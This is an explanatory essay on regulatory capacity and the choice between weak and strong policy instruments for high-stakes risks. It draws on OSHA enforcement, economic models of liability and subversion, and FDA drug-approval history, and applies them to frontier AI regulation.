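# Regulatory capacity and the use of weak policy instruments against high-stakes technological risks

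## What are regulatory capacity and weak policy instruments?

Regulatory capacity is a government agency's ability to make firms follow rules. It depends on the agency's legal powers, access to information, expertise, staff, money, independence and record of enforcement. A policy instrument is a tool a government uses to try to change behaviour, such as a disclosure rule, a licence or a ban. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have long studied both in fields such as medicine, aviation and banking. Both are now at issue for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

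An instrument's effect depends heavily on the agency that administers it. Suppose two countries pass the same law, requiring 6,000 factories in each to fit guards on dangerous machines. One country has 600 inspectors and the other has 30. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo 2019), a survey of large US federal regulators, put the monitoring staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety regulator, at about 1,830 and its inspections at 35,822 a year, or roughly twenty per person. At that pace, the 600 inspectors reach every factory twice a year, while the 30 reach each one about once in ten years. Suppose also that the fine is $100,000 and the guards cost $20,000 a year. The expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment, is about $100,000 for a year without guards in the first country and about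 $10,000 in the second. A manager who thinks only of money will therefore fit the guards only in the first country.

OSHA itself has gone part of the way from well staffed to thinly staffed. EHS Today's *The Incredible Shrinking OSHA* cites an analysis by the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, which found nearly 15 inspectors per million workers in 1980 and close to 6 in recent years. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* cites the federation's figures that, at 2026 staffing levels, federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit every workplace in their jurisdiction once.

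### The parts of capacity

Regulatory capacity depends on more than headcount. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them in the United States, and described auditors by their independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. A government regulator also needs legal powers and a record that leads firms to expect it to use them.

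Agencies differ in their legal powers to inspect firms. Three of the nineteen agencies in Van Loo's survey have no authority to enter a firm's premises on a routine visit: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, and two employment agencies. FTC lawyers looking for deceptive advertising rely on complaints, industry conferences and, in some cases, watching television. An Environmental Protection Agency inspector, by contrast, can enter a plant and take samples without suspecting a violation, if the visit is part of a neutral inspection plan.

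An agency with the power to demand information also needs to know which companies to question. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such thresholds suit a period when progress comes from huge training runs, since regulators can track the chips and electricity those runs use. If companies find other ways to reach the same capabilities, regulators may keep all their legal powers but fail to identify the models that pose such a risk.

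An agency's expertise is reflected in its staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but no more than 20% of the staff who oversee credit-rating agencies at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This difference may be reasonable, because the FDA judges products itself while the SEC's office mostly monitors private raters.

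A regulator can lose staff and money quickly. The Labor Department's inspector general counted 846 OSHA inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

The usual worry about independence is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Until 2010 one US agency, the Minerals Management Service, collected the government's revenue from offshore oil and policed safety on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and sank, the Department of the Interior broke the agency into three and put revenue and safety enforcement in separate offices.

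Finally, firms learn from an agency's past actions. In one recent nine-month period, OSHA imposed $94 million in penalties, 47% below the level for the same months over the previous 17 years, according to figures in Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026). The senators who publicised the drop warned that employers may take less care if they think a heavy fine is unlikely.

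### From a promise to a ban

The table below runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | What the state must know | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Which firms matter | Persuade them to sign, and notice if they stop complying |
| Disclosure | Which facts are worth publishing, and whether the published ones are true | Set the form of the report and penalise silence or falsehood |
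| Registration | Who carries on the activity | Keep a register and find those who stay off it |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident | Collect reports, investigate them and warn others |
| Liability | Who caused a harm, once it has happened | Run courts that can trace the cause and collect damages |
| Audit | What a competent check looks like | Do the checking, or check the private auditors |
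| Binding standard | What safe practice consists of | Write the standard, inspect, punish breaches and revise it |
| Licence or pre-market approval | Whether this firm or product is safe enough, before any harm | Review evidence, refuse when necessary and withstand the pressure that follows |
| Ban | Where the forbidden activity begins, and who is hiding it | Detect it and stop it |

A weak instrument cannot by itself stop a dangerous activity, because it is voluntary, only gathers information, or carries small or unlikely penalties. A strong instrument lets a government stop or prevent the activity. Licences, pre-market approval and bans are strong, while instruments such as voluntary commitments and incident reporting are weak. Liability, audits and binding standards can be either. An audit is strong if it can keep an aircraft on the ground, but weak if it ends in a report nobody has to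 act on. Liability can run to enormous sums, but it is imposed after the harm and does little to deter a "judgment-proof" firm, one whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause.

The amount a state needs to know does not rise steadily down the table. Pre-market approval probably requires the most knowledge, since officials have to judge each product on its merits before anyone has used it. A ban can require less, because officials need only recognise the forbidden thing and find it. Disclosure can require more than it appears to, because someone may have to establish whether a company's statements are true.

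An instrument's legal form also does not determine its strength. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 belongs near the top of the table because, although it is a statute, it works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private firms.

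### The enforcement pyramid

In practice, regulators combine mild and severe instruments. The best-known account of how they do this is the enforcement pyramid, part of the theory of responsive regulation developed by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* summarises it. An inspector who finds a problem starts with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the peak, permanent loss of the licence. The width of each layer shows its share of enforcement, so most enforcement happens at the base, through persuasion.

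Braithwaite argued that most firms obey the law most of the time because it is the law, but some obey only when it pays, and the same executive may think either way on different days. Some firms will therefore exploit an agency that only persuades, while an agency that mostly punishes will antagonise firms that meant to comply, and its mine inspectors will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar conclusion by treating regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both lose if cheating becomes the habit. In many such games, the regulator does best by cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it, and forgiving it once it complies again.

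Persuasion works as a first step because the firm knows that tougher sanctions can follow. An agency with a series of smaller sanctions can apply more pressure than one with a single severe sanction that it dare not use. For example, if a broadcasting regulator's only real power is to take a television station off the air, the threat carries little weight because stations know that hardly any offence would justify it.

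Some of the evidence is consistent with a working enforcement pyramid. Van Loo reports that in fiscal year 2016 the FDA's inspection staff issued 14,590 warning letters, while its legal division took 21 enforcement actions, meaning injunctions and seizures. But a timid agency could also produce counts like these. Braithwaite drew on a study of 96 Australian regulators that found a cluster he called "benign big guns". These agencies hardly ever used their strongest powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks and the oil and gas regulators' power to halt production on a rig. He acknowledged that the data could not show whether such agencies achieved more than the rest.

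Escalation has also proved hard to carry out. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of his own work, Braithwaite accepts that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations and proposes that they recruit a network of other bodies to add to the pressure. The pyramid's popularity with regulators is poor evidence that it works because, as Mascini (2013) suggests in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, officials liked it partly for endorsing their professional autonomy.

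Even so, the theory implies that a warning letter from an agency that can revoke a licence is, in effect, a different instrument from an identical letter from an agency that cannot.

### Weakness on paper and weakness in practice

A policy instrument can fail because the law gives officials too little power, or because officials cannot use the power they have. Prabhakar and colleagues separate these problems when they score national AI policies. They assess what the policy documents provide and how ready institutions are to carry it out, but they do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. Formal power and capacity can each be adequate or inadequate, which gives four cases.

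| | High capacity | Low capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **High formal power** | Strong on paper and in practice: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design, and has thousands of staff for inspection and related work | Strong on paper only: inspectors may order a mine evacuated, but do not visit it |
| **Low formal power** | Weak on paper, with some force in practice: skilled inspectors visit often and bargain hard, although the fines behind them are tiny | Weak on paper and in practice: a voluntary code that no official has the job of checking |

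The unvisited mine is a real case, reported by Mining Connection. An inspector general found that the US mine-safety regulator had left 176 mines uninspected for at least two consecutive years, after changing its requirements for mines that inspectors could not get into at first. Van Loo had counted about 1,500 monitoring staff at the agency a few years earlier, so a gap in inspections can come from an internal procedure as well as from a shortage of people. Like the hard-bargaining inspectors, British water-pollution officers in the early 1980s kept up an air of inevitability even though the courts imposed trivial fines. Braithwaite considered it an open question how far a regulator can go on bluffing in this way.

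The remedies differ too. An agency with weak powers needs new legislation, while one that cannot use its powers needs money, staff or better management. If a legislature responds to the second agency's failures by passing a stricter law, it may change very little.

### How to measure capacity

Budgets are the easiest figures to find, but the same budget buys less expertise in some fields than in others. In salary data collected by Stein and colleagues, a deep-learning engineer earns $150,000 to $182,000 a year and a financial accountant $85,000 to $95,000. At those salaries, a regulator could pay for little more than half as many deep-learning engineers as accountants.

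Headcounts are a better measure of capacity, but they mean little without knowing the size of the job. Stein and colleagues estimated that about 1,800 public staff work on auditing in aviation, 1,200 in medical devices and 30 in securities ratings, or about 29, 6.5 and 0.2 people per billion dollars of industry revenue, respectively. They call these rough approximations, and some rest on bold assumptions, such as that an office splits its staff evenly among its listed duties. Headcounts can also double depending on who is included. The figure of about 6 OSHA inspectors per million workers is consistent with counting only federal staff. The inspector general's figure of one for every 84,000 workers, or about 12 per million, includes inspectors employed by the states.

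Van Loo compared the number of "monitors" at each agency, meaning staff who regularly obtain non-public information from firms, with the number of legal staff. Monitors made up 98% of the combined group at the FDA, 93% at the FAA, 53% at the SEC and 3% at the FTC, where he found about 20 monitors and 711 lawyers. Stein and colleagues reproduce these shares in an appendix. The calculation leaves out all employees who are neither monitors nor lawyers, so the FDA's 98% is not a share of its whole staff. Van Loo also had to make judgement calls, such as counting FDA scientists, engineers and medical officers as monitors, and he warns that he may have over- or undercounted. Most of the data date from around 2016. Above all, the share describes an agency's emphasis and not its size, and it would rise if the agency dismissed lawyers. The share is 97% at the credit-union regulator, which has 886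 monitors, and 95% at the meat inspection service, which has 8,107.

Counts of an agency's activity can mislead. The FDA carried out 164,696 surprise inspections of tobacco shops in 2016, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants all year, so a high total doesn't mean that the country watches cigarettes more closely than reactors. Fines are just as ambiguous, since a fall may mean that firms are safer or that inspectors are idle. These measures are best read together, and even then they describe an agency's effort, not the harm it has prevented.

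### High-stakes risks

A high-stakes risk is one whose harm could be very large, may be impossible to reverse, and would fall on people outside the transaction. A nuclear accident is the standard example, because it can harm people downwind who neither sold the electricity nor necessarily bought it. Stein and colleagues use a related idea, "criticality", which depends on the potential harm to third parties, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify a firm's claims, and how sensitive the information involved is. Their comparison found that public bodies tended to do more of the checking themselves where criticality was high, but it did not test whether this made anyone safer. For frontier AI, the dangers that lawmakers have in mind include help with biological or chemical attacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. The offices that monitor these dangers are new and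 have what Caputo, writing about the EU's office, calls "scarce resources".

Two parts of the definition, who is at risk and how severe the harm is, make lessons from older industries harder to apply. Medicines and airliners mostly endanger their users, who can at least switch to a competitor. The enforcement pyramid assumes that an inspector can try persuasion and move to a stronger measure if it fails, but if the first failure is a catastrophe, it may be too late to escalate.

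A government facing a risk of this kind may be unable to pass a strong instrument or to staff one. Whether it should then settle for a weak instrument depends on whether weak instruments reduce the danger at all, and on whether they help bring about stronger rules or prevent them.

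## When does theory favour a weaker instrument, a stronger one or none?

A government choosing between instruments needs some idea of how firms will respond to each. Economists usually start with a firm that cares only about money. If g is its gain from breaking a rule, p the chance of punishment and F the fine, the firm complies when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

p × F ≥ g.

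Suppose a company has a turnover of $20 billion a year and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does for makers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is then $600 million. If the company could save $100 million by skipping a safety test, the chance of being fined that amount must be at least 1 in 6 to deter it. If it could gain $1 billion by releasing a product too early, even certain punishment would not deter it, because it would still profit after paying the fine. More inspectors might deter the company from skipping the test, but preventing the early release would require a higher cap or a different instrument.

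Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, modelled a firm whose research might produce something beneficial or harmful. They compared no regulation, fines for harmful products and two kinds of pre-market approval. Lenient approval lets the firm sell its product unless tests show that it is harmful, while strict approval requires tests to show that it is beneficial. If fines have no upper limit, approval is never the best choice, because officials can adjust a fine to the danger but can only answer yes or no to an application. In practice a firm cannot pay more than it has, which changes the result. In the model the most harmful actions are also the most profitable, so firms will take them even at the risk of the maximum fine. As harm becomes more likely, the best policy moves from no regulation to fines, and then to strict approval.

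In the same model, a weaker instrument can be the better choice. A firm decides how much to spend on research before it knows whether the result will be harmful, so strict rules also discourage research that would have turned out well. When harm is unlikely enough, this loss outweighs the protection that strict rules provide.

### Liability or a required standard

A firm may have to compensate the people it harms as well as pay fines. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when the prospect of paying compensation controls risk better than a safety standard. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

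Liability works well when the people creating a risk understand it best. No agency could know how much care is needed to fell a particular tree beside a neighbour's garage. For technical hazards, such as chemicals that may cause cancer, an agency's specialists may know more than the firm. Liability works poorly when victims cannot trace a harm to its source, when the harm appears decades later, or when each victim loses too little to bother suing. But it costs little to run, because courts are needed only after an accident, while inspectors must visit careful firms too.

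A firm's ability to pay matters most for very large harms. Suppose a company has assets of $500 billion and could cause $10 trillion of damage. It can lose at most 5% of the damage. If a precaution costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it saves society an average of $10 billion a year, ten times its cost. It saves the company only $500 million a year, so a company concerned only with money will not take it. A 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit would halve the company's incentive again.

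Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, object that this argument applies best to small firms, while governments mostly regulate large corporations with substantial assets and insurance. The objection is fair for ordinary accidents, but even the largest company would be unable to pay damages for a $10 trillion harm.

Shavell set out the mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let a(x) be the chance of an accident when a firm spends x on care, and h the harm the accident would do. Society does best if each firm minimises x + a(x) × h. A firm with assets y and a chance q of being sued will instead minimise

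x + a(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm therefore takes too little care whenever it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay in full. Regulation has a different flaw. The regulator knows how harms vary across the industry but not which firm is which, so it sets one standard for all, at the level that suits a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

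Using both instruments partly corrects each flaw. The standard forces every firm to take some care, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to take more. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard, which spares the safer firms some unnecessary expense. In Shavell's example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the firm. If the regulator acted alone, the best standard would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

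| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard when used together | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing. The same would hold in an industry where every firm had $500 billion and could cause $10 trillion of harm, if the regulator set the right standard and enforced it. In Shavell's model, then, the case for using both instruments disappears for the largest harms, where only the required standard makes firms take care.

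Schwartzstein and Shleifer also give a reason for regulation and liability to offset each other. Fear of a mistaken verdict may stop a company from building a safe nuclear plant that the country needs. If a regulator has already examined the design and found it safe, the law could reduce or remove the company's liability. Removing it is clearly right if the regulator never approves an unsafe design. If the regulator sometimes does, the company should keep some liability unless society would still gain from the unsafe plants. An agency with few experts is likely to make more of these errors, so its approval is a weaker reason for protecting a company from lawsuits.

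Shavell's standard is a strong instrument, since a firm must meet it before it may operate. He assumes that firms obey, and adds in a note that imperfect enforcement would not change the analysis in any essential way. That is hard to accept when an agency has few staff, because firms have less reason to meet a standard that inspectors seldom check, just as they have less reason to take care under liability when victims seldom sue.

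### When firms can subvert the law

A firm can also fight its punishment by bribing or intimidating officials, delaying a case for years or paying for a political campaign against the people pursuing it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, call this subversion and put it at the centre of their model. In the model, subversion costs the firm money, and if a fine is larger than that cost, the firm will subvert the law instead of paying.

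Suppose precautions cost a firm $10 million and reduce the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the precautions are missing, an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing. The government can fine the firm for lacking the precautions (regulation), for having an accident without them (negligence), or for having any accident (strict liability).

| Regime | Chance that the firm pays if it skips the precautions | Chance that it pays if it takes them | Smallest fine that works |
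|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 50% | 0% | $20 million |
| Negligence | 10% | 0% | $100 million |
| Strict liability | 10% | 5% | $200 million |

If subversion costs $50 million, the firm will submit to the regulator's $20 million fine but will subvert enforcement of the penalties that liability requires, so only regulation works. If subversion costs $150 million, negligence works too, and above $200 million so does strict liability. Strict liability is then the best choice, because it leaves firms free to skip precautions that would do no good in their case. If subversion costs only $15 million, none of the three works.

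Which instrument theory favours depends on the size of the firm. If the firm triples in size, its precautions cost $30 million and the smallest effective regulatory fine rises to $60 million. If subversion still costs $50 million, regulation no longer works, even though the law and the agency are unchanged.

Glaeser and Shleifer used the model to explain why the United States turned from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917. Railroads and industrial trusts had grown large enough to overpower the courts. In 1888 one modest Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the Massachusetts state government. Glaeser and Shleifer cite an estimate that families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and that about 40% received nothing. The model also accounts for the breakup of trusts, which made firms smaller, and for a professional civil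 service, which made officials harder to bribe. This history fits the model well, but it is a weak test because Glaeser and Shleifer built the model to explain it.

In the model, doing nothing is the best policy in two cases. The first is when subversion costs less than the smallest fine that would work. Firms will then ignore any rule, and the country will have the same accidents plus the cost of the corruption. The second is when the precautions cost more than the harm they prevent, because the regulator must impose them on firms that do not need them. In the example, if the precautions help only half of the firms, regulation is worthwhile only if an accident does more than $400 million of damage. For a high-stakes risk the damage will usually be far above any such threshold, so the case for doing nothing has to rest on the claim that nobody can enforce the rule.

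In 1992 the Russian government, under pressure from Western donors, set up an anti-monopoly commission. The commission could not stand up to large enterprises, so it listed small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their local market power. Some owners paid bribes to get off the lists. Glaeser and Shleifer contrast Poland with the Czech Republic, which had a similar income in the 1990s. The Czech government left its securities market to the courts, which failed to deal with widespread fraud, and the market collapsed. Poland created an independent commission with strict rules, and its market grew quickly. Two countries can't prove the theory, but the comparison suggests that a state with middling institutions can sometimes make regulation work where courts fail.

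The model also undermines the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a government could save money on enforcement by hiring few inspectors and compensating with enormous fines. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that a larger fine gives the firm more reason to subvert the law, and that once the fine exceeds the cost of subversion, raising it further adds no deterrence.

In the published article of the same title, Glaeser and Shleifer (2003) added the option of combining litigation with regulation. With the numbers above, a combination could help if subversion costs $17 million, which is too little for any single regime to work. A $17 million fine from the inspector and another $17 million from a court after an accident give a combined expected penalty of $10.2 million, just above the cost of the precautions. This works only if the firm must subvert the inspector and the court separately.

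Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, attributed the spread of regulation around the world mainly to the failure of courts to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, an article in *Public Choice*, disputes this. It argues that regulators are also open to bias and subversion, so neither regulators nor courts are better in general. More depends on how an institution works, including whether it is centralised and whether rival interests can contest its decisions.

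Glaeser and Shleifer concede that firms can capture regulators, and that this possibility favours doing nothing. They argue that regulation can still work better than litigation, even if regulators are no more honest than judges, because regulatory fines are smaller than damages awards and so less worth fighting. But this argument applies to modest fines that inspectors impose often. Refusing or revoking a licence can put a company out of business, so the company has as much reason to fight it as to fight a huge damages award. The strongest instruments therefore need agencies that are especially hard to subvert.

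### Simple limits

Rules also differ in how easy it is to detect a violation. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001), Glaeser and Shleifer asked why governments so often limit or forbid an activity when most economists would prefer to tax it. Their main example is the sale of alcohol on Sundays. A Sunday tax would let the keenest customers keep buying at a higher price, but a shop could record its Sunday sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the accounts to find out. If the law forbids Sunday sales, an inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any neighbour can report a violation.

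An enforcer in their model pursues a case only if the reward exceeds the cost. Suppose the reward is $10,000, proving a violation in court costs $6,000, and discovering unpaid tax costs another $8,000. A tax case then costs $14,000, so nobody will enforce the tax. Violations of a ban cost almost nothing to discover, so a ban case costs about $6,000 and is worth pursuing. The ban is cruder, since it also stops sales that do more good than harm, but it may still be better than a tax that nobody collects. If proving a violation in court cost more than $10,000, the government could enforce neither.

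This gives a weak agency a reason to choose what looks like a strong instrument, if violations are easy to see. The EU's threshold for training computation has a similar appeal, because officials can count arithmetic operations more easily than they can judge danger. But a measure that is easy to check may lose its connection to the risk, as Caputo warned about the EU threshold.

Stricter limits can also increase the overuse they are meant to reduce. Berg and Kim model a shared resource that too many people use in *Quantity Restrictions with Imperfect Enforcement in an Overused Commons*. A tighter limit puts more people in violation, which lowers the chance of catching any one of them and encourages others to break the rule. They conclude that the best limit is neither very strict nor very permissive.

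### States with limited capacity

Jean-Jacques Laffont spent much of his last decade adapting the theory of regulation to poor countries, mostly for utilities such as electricity, water and telephones. *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2009) reviews this work and concludes that advisers often recommended regulatory models that did not suit the countries adopting them. *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries* (Wren-Lewis, 2010), which includes a version of that review, describes four weaknesses: regulators lack money and skilled staff, officials do not answer to the public, governments cannot commit to keeping their promises, and tax systems raise money inefficiently. In one survey of regulators in developing countries, 44% admitted that they lacked a good understanding of the different ways to regulate profits and prices.

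Laffont advised agencies with few skilled staff to use rules that require little information. Beato and Laffont (2002), in *Competition in Public Utilities in Developing Countries*, applied this to the prices that a monopoly may charge. If the regulator reimburses a company's costs but has no competent auditors, the company can inflate those costs without limit. The regulator should instead fix a price and let the company keep whatever it saves. Meanwhile, the government should train auditors so that it can later switch to rules that depend on knowing the company's costs. Laffont also favoured having one agency regulate several industries, so that scarce lawyers and engineers could be shared among them.

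Corruption can reverse this advice. A fixed price may leave an efficient company with large profits, which give it a motive and the means to bribe the regulator to keep quiet about its true costs. Where bribery is easy, reimbursing more of the company's costs may work better, because it reduces the profits at stake. Several agencies may also be safer than one, because each risks being exposed by another if it hides something. A country that is short of both experts and honest officials therefore gets conflicting advice, which is one reason Estache and Wren-Lewis reject a universal best practice.

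Wren-Lewis also examined data on 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American countries from 1995 to 2007. The results suggest that creating an independent regulator made firms more efficient where the regulator was well governed, but may have made them less efficient where it was badly governed. This is some of the most direct evidence that the same reform can help or hurt depending on how well the regulator is governed, although it concerns firms' efficiency and not their safety.

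Doing without a specialised regulator did not work well even in a rich country. New Zealand at first relied on general competition law and the courts to control its telephone and power companies. Beato and Laffont report that cases were slow and that rapid technical change made it hard to show a company had abused its position. After some years the government accepted that it needed more regulatory control.

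These lessons only partly apply to dangerous technologies. A fixed price rewards a company for cutting costs, including the cost of safety. A regulator that sets the wrong price for water can also correct it at the next review, which may not be possible after a mistake with a dangerous technology.

### A catastrophe that happens once

Most of these models suit accidents that are fairly common and society survives. Liability becomes much harder to use if a disaster is very rare. Suppose a firm that skips the $10 million precautions in the earlier example has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. A negligence rule would then need a penalty of $100 billion to deter it. The smallest effective regulatory fine is still $20 million, because it depends on the chance that an inspector notices the missing precautions, not on the chance of an accident.

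Regulators also have little evidence about rare disasters. Shavell assumes that the regulator knows how the possible harms vary across an industry, and Glaeser and Shleifer assume that everyone knows how far precautions reduce the danger. An agency can estimate such numbers from past accidents for factory fires, but not for a catastrophe without precedent. Shavell shows that regulation can correct for firms underestimating a danger if the regulator knows better. Regulation doesn't have this advantage if the regulator makes the same mistake.

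Shavell also adds up expected costs, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 billion. A society could recover from the smaller loss but perhaps not from the larger one, so it may reasonably pay more to avoid the risk of the larger loss.

The choice of instrument also depends on timing. Beato and Laffont suggest that a government with little credibility can earn trust by dealing fairly with the same firms over many years. An irreversible failure could happen before it has earned that trust. Immordino and colleagues assume that officials are as likely to find evidence of harm before a product is sold as afterwards. If the harm is irreversible, evidence that arrives afterwards cannot prevent it, which strengthens the case for requiring approval before sale. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) models a regulator that can act only once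 a product is on the market. The regulator has a limited budget for investigations and, under some laws, can ban a product without proof of harm. It can prevent a catastrophe only if an investigation uncovers the danger in time or the law lets it act on suspicion.

When an agency's tests rarely give a clear answer, a lenient rule for approval before sale will let nearly every product through, much as if there were no regulation, while a strict rule will let hardly any through, much as if there were a ban. The legal rule for what officials do when they are unsure may therefore matter more than whether the law requires approval at all.

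## What does drug regulation show about giving an agency the power to say no?

United States drug law has used two opposite rules for cases in which officials are unsure. From 1938 to 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. Since 1962, a company has had to wait until the FDA agrees. Proposals for approving AI models before release often cite the FDA, and economists have tried to measure the drawbacks of its move from a lenient to a strict form of pre-market approval.

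### Three laws

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made it illegal to sell contaminated or falsely labelled drugs across state lines. Companies did not need permission to sell a drug, so officials had to find a bad product on the market, test it and win a case in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered false statements about a drug's ingredients, but not false claims about what it could cure. Congress banned those claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

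In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing the mixture on animals. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was not an offence, so inspectors could seize the bottles only because the company had labelled the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

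Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse. If it did nothing, the drug could go on sale.

The next change began as a campaign about prices, when Senator Estes Kefauver started holding hearings in 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. His bill made little progress until news spread that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe deformities in babies. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, describes the main changes that followed in 1962. Companies had to prove not only that a drug was safe but also that it did what they claimed. The FDA no longer faced a time limit, and it gained control over human trials, which it could stop or change at any point.

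### From the first human trial to a decision

| Stage | What the company does | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Tests the drug on cells and animals and submits a trial plan | Block the trial within 30 days |
| Phase 1 | Gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose | Stop the trial or order changes |
| Phase 2 | Tests it on up to a few hundred patients for signs of benefit | Stop the trial, or advise on the design of the next one |
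| Phase 3 | Compares it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients | Stop the trial or order changes |
| Application | Submits its data on chemistry, manufacturing, safety and effectiveness | Refuse within 60 days to consider an incomplete application |
| Review | Answers questions and opens its factories to inspectors | Approve the drug, or send a letter explaining why not |

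The FDA aims to decide on a novel drug within 12 months of receiving the application, or eight months for a priority drug, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*. It often says no at first. It approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal year 2024 in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. Companies abandon many other drugs before applying.

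Much of the evidence in these applications would not exist if companies could sell drugs without it. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 of every 1,000 patients. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Under the 1906 law, the government would have had to run such a trial itself for every drug it suspected. The company had little reason to run one, because it could already sell the drug and a bad result would hurt sales. Under the 1962 law, the company cannot sell the drug until it produces convincing evidence, so it loses money for as long as doubt remains.

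This arrangement costs the government little. Peltzman estimated that by 1970 the 1962 law was adding between $7 million and $15 million a year to the FDA's budget. His estimates of research costs imply that it also added about $235 million a year, roughly 15 to 35 times as much, to the cost of developing the drugs that companies still pursued. But the companies that pay for the trials also design them and profit from good results, so the FDA needs statisticians, doctors and chemists who can recognise a badly designed trial or a misleading analysis.

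### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced if Congress had not changed the law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a compound that nobody had sold before. Its inputs were past prescription sales, past spending on doctors and the number of compounds already introduced. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new compounds a year, but companies introduced about 16.

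This decline would have been welcome if most of the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors gradually stop prescribing drugs that do not work. If many new drugs had been worthless before 1962, their share of prescriptions should have fallen as they aged. Instead, drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that the law had reduced the number of good and bad drugs alike, much as an arbitrary quota would have.

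He estimated the loss as the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs and what they would have been charged. By this measure, one year's missing drugs cost patients about $42 million in benefits every year. If that loss is permanent and discounted at 10%, it totals $420 million, which he adjusted for changes in demand and for drugs that become obsolete.

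| Effect of the law on patients, as of 1970 | Peltzman's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because companies introduced fewer new drugs | $300–400 million |
| Higher prices because old drugs faced less competition | About $50 million |
| Savings on ineffective drugs, judging by sales | Trivial |
| Savings on ineffective drugs, judging by experts' ratings | $100–150 million, or less than half that if doctors learn from experience |

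Overall, he compared the law to a tax of 5–10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescription drugs each year.

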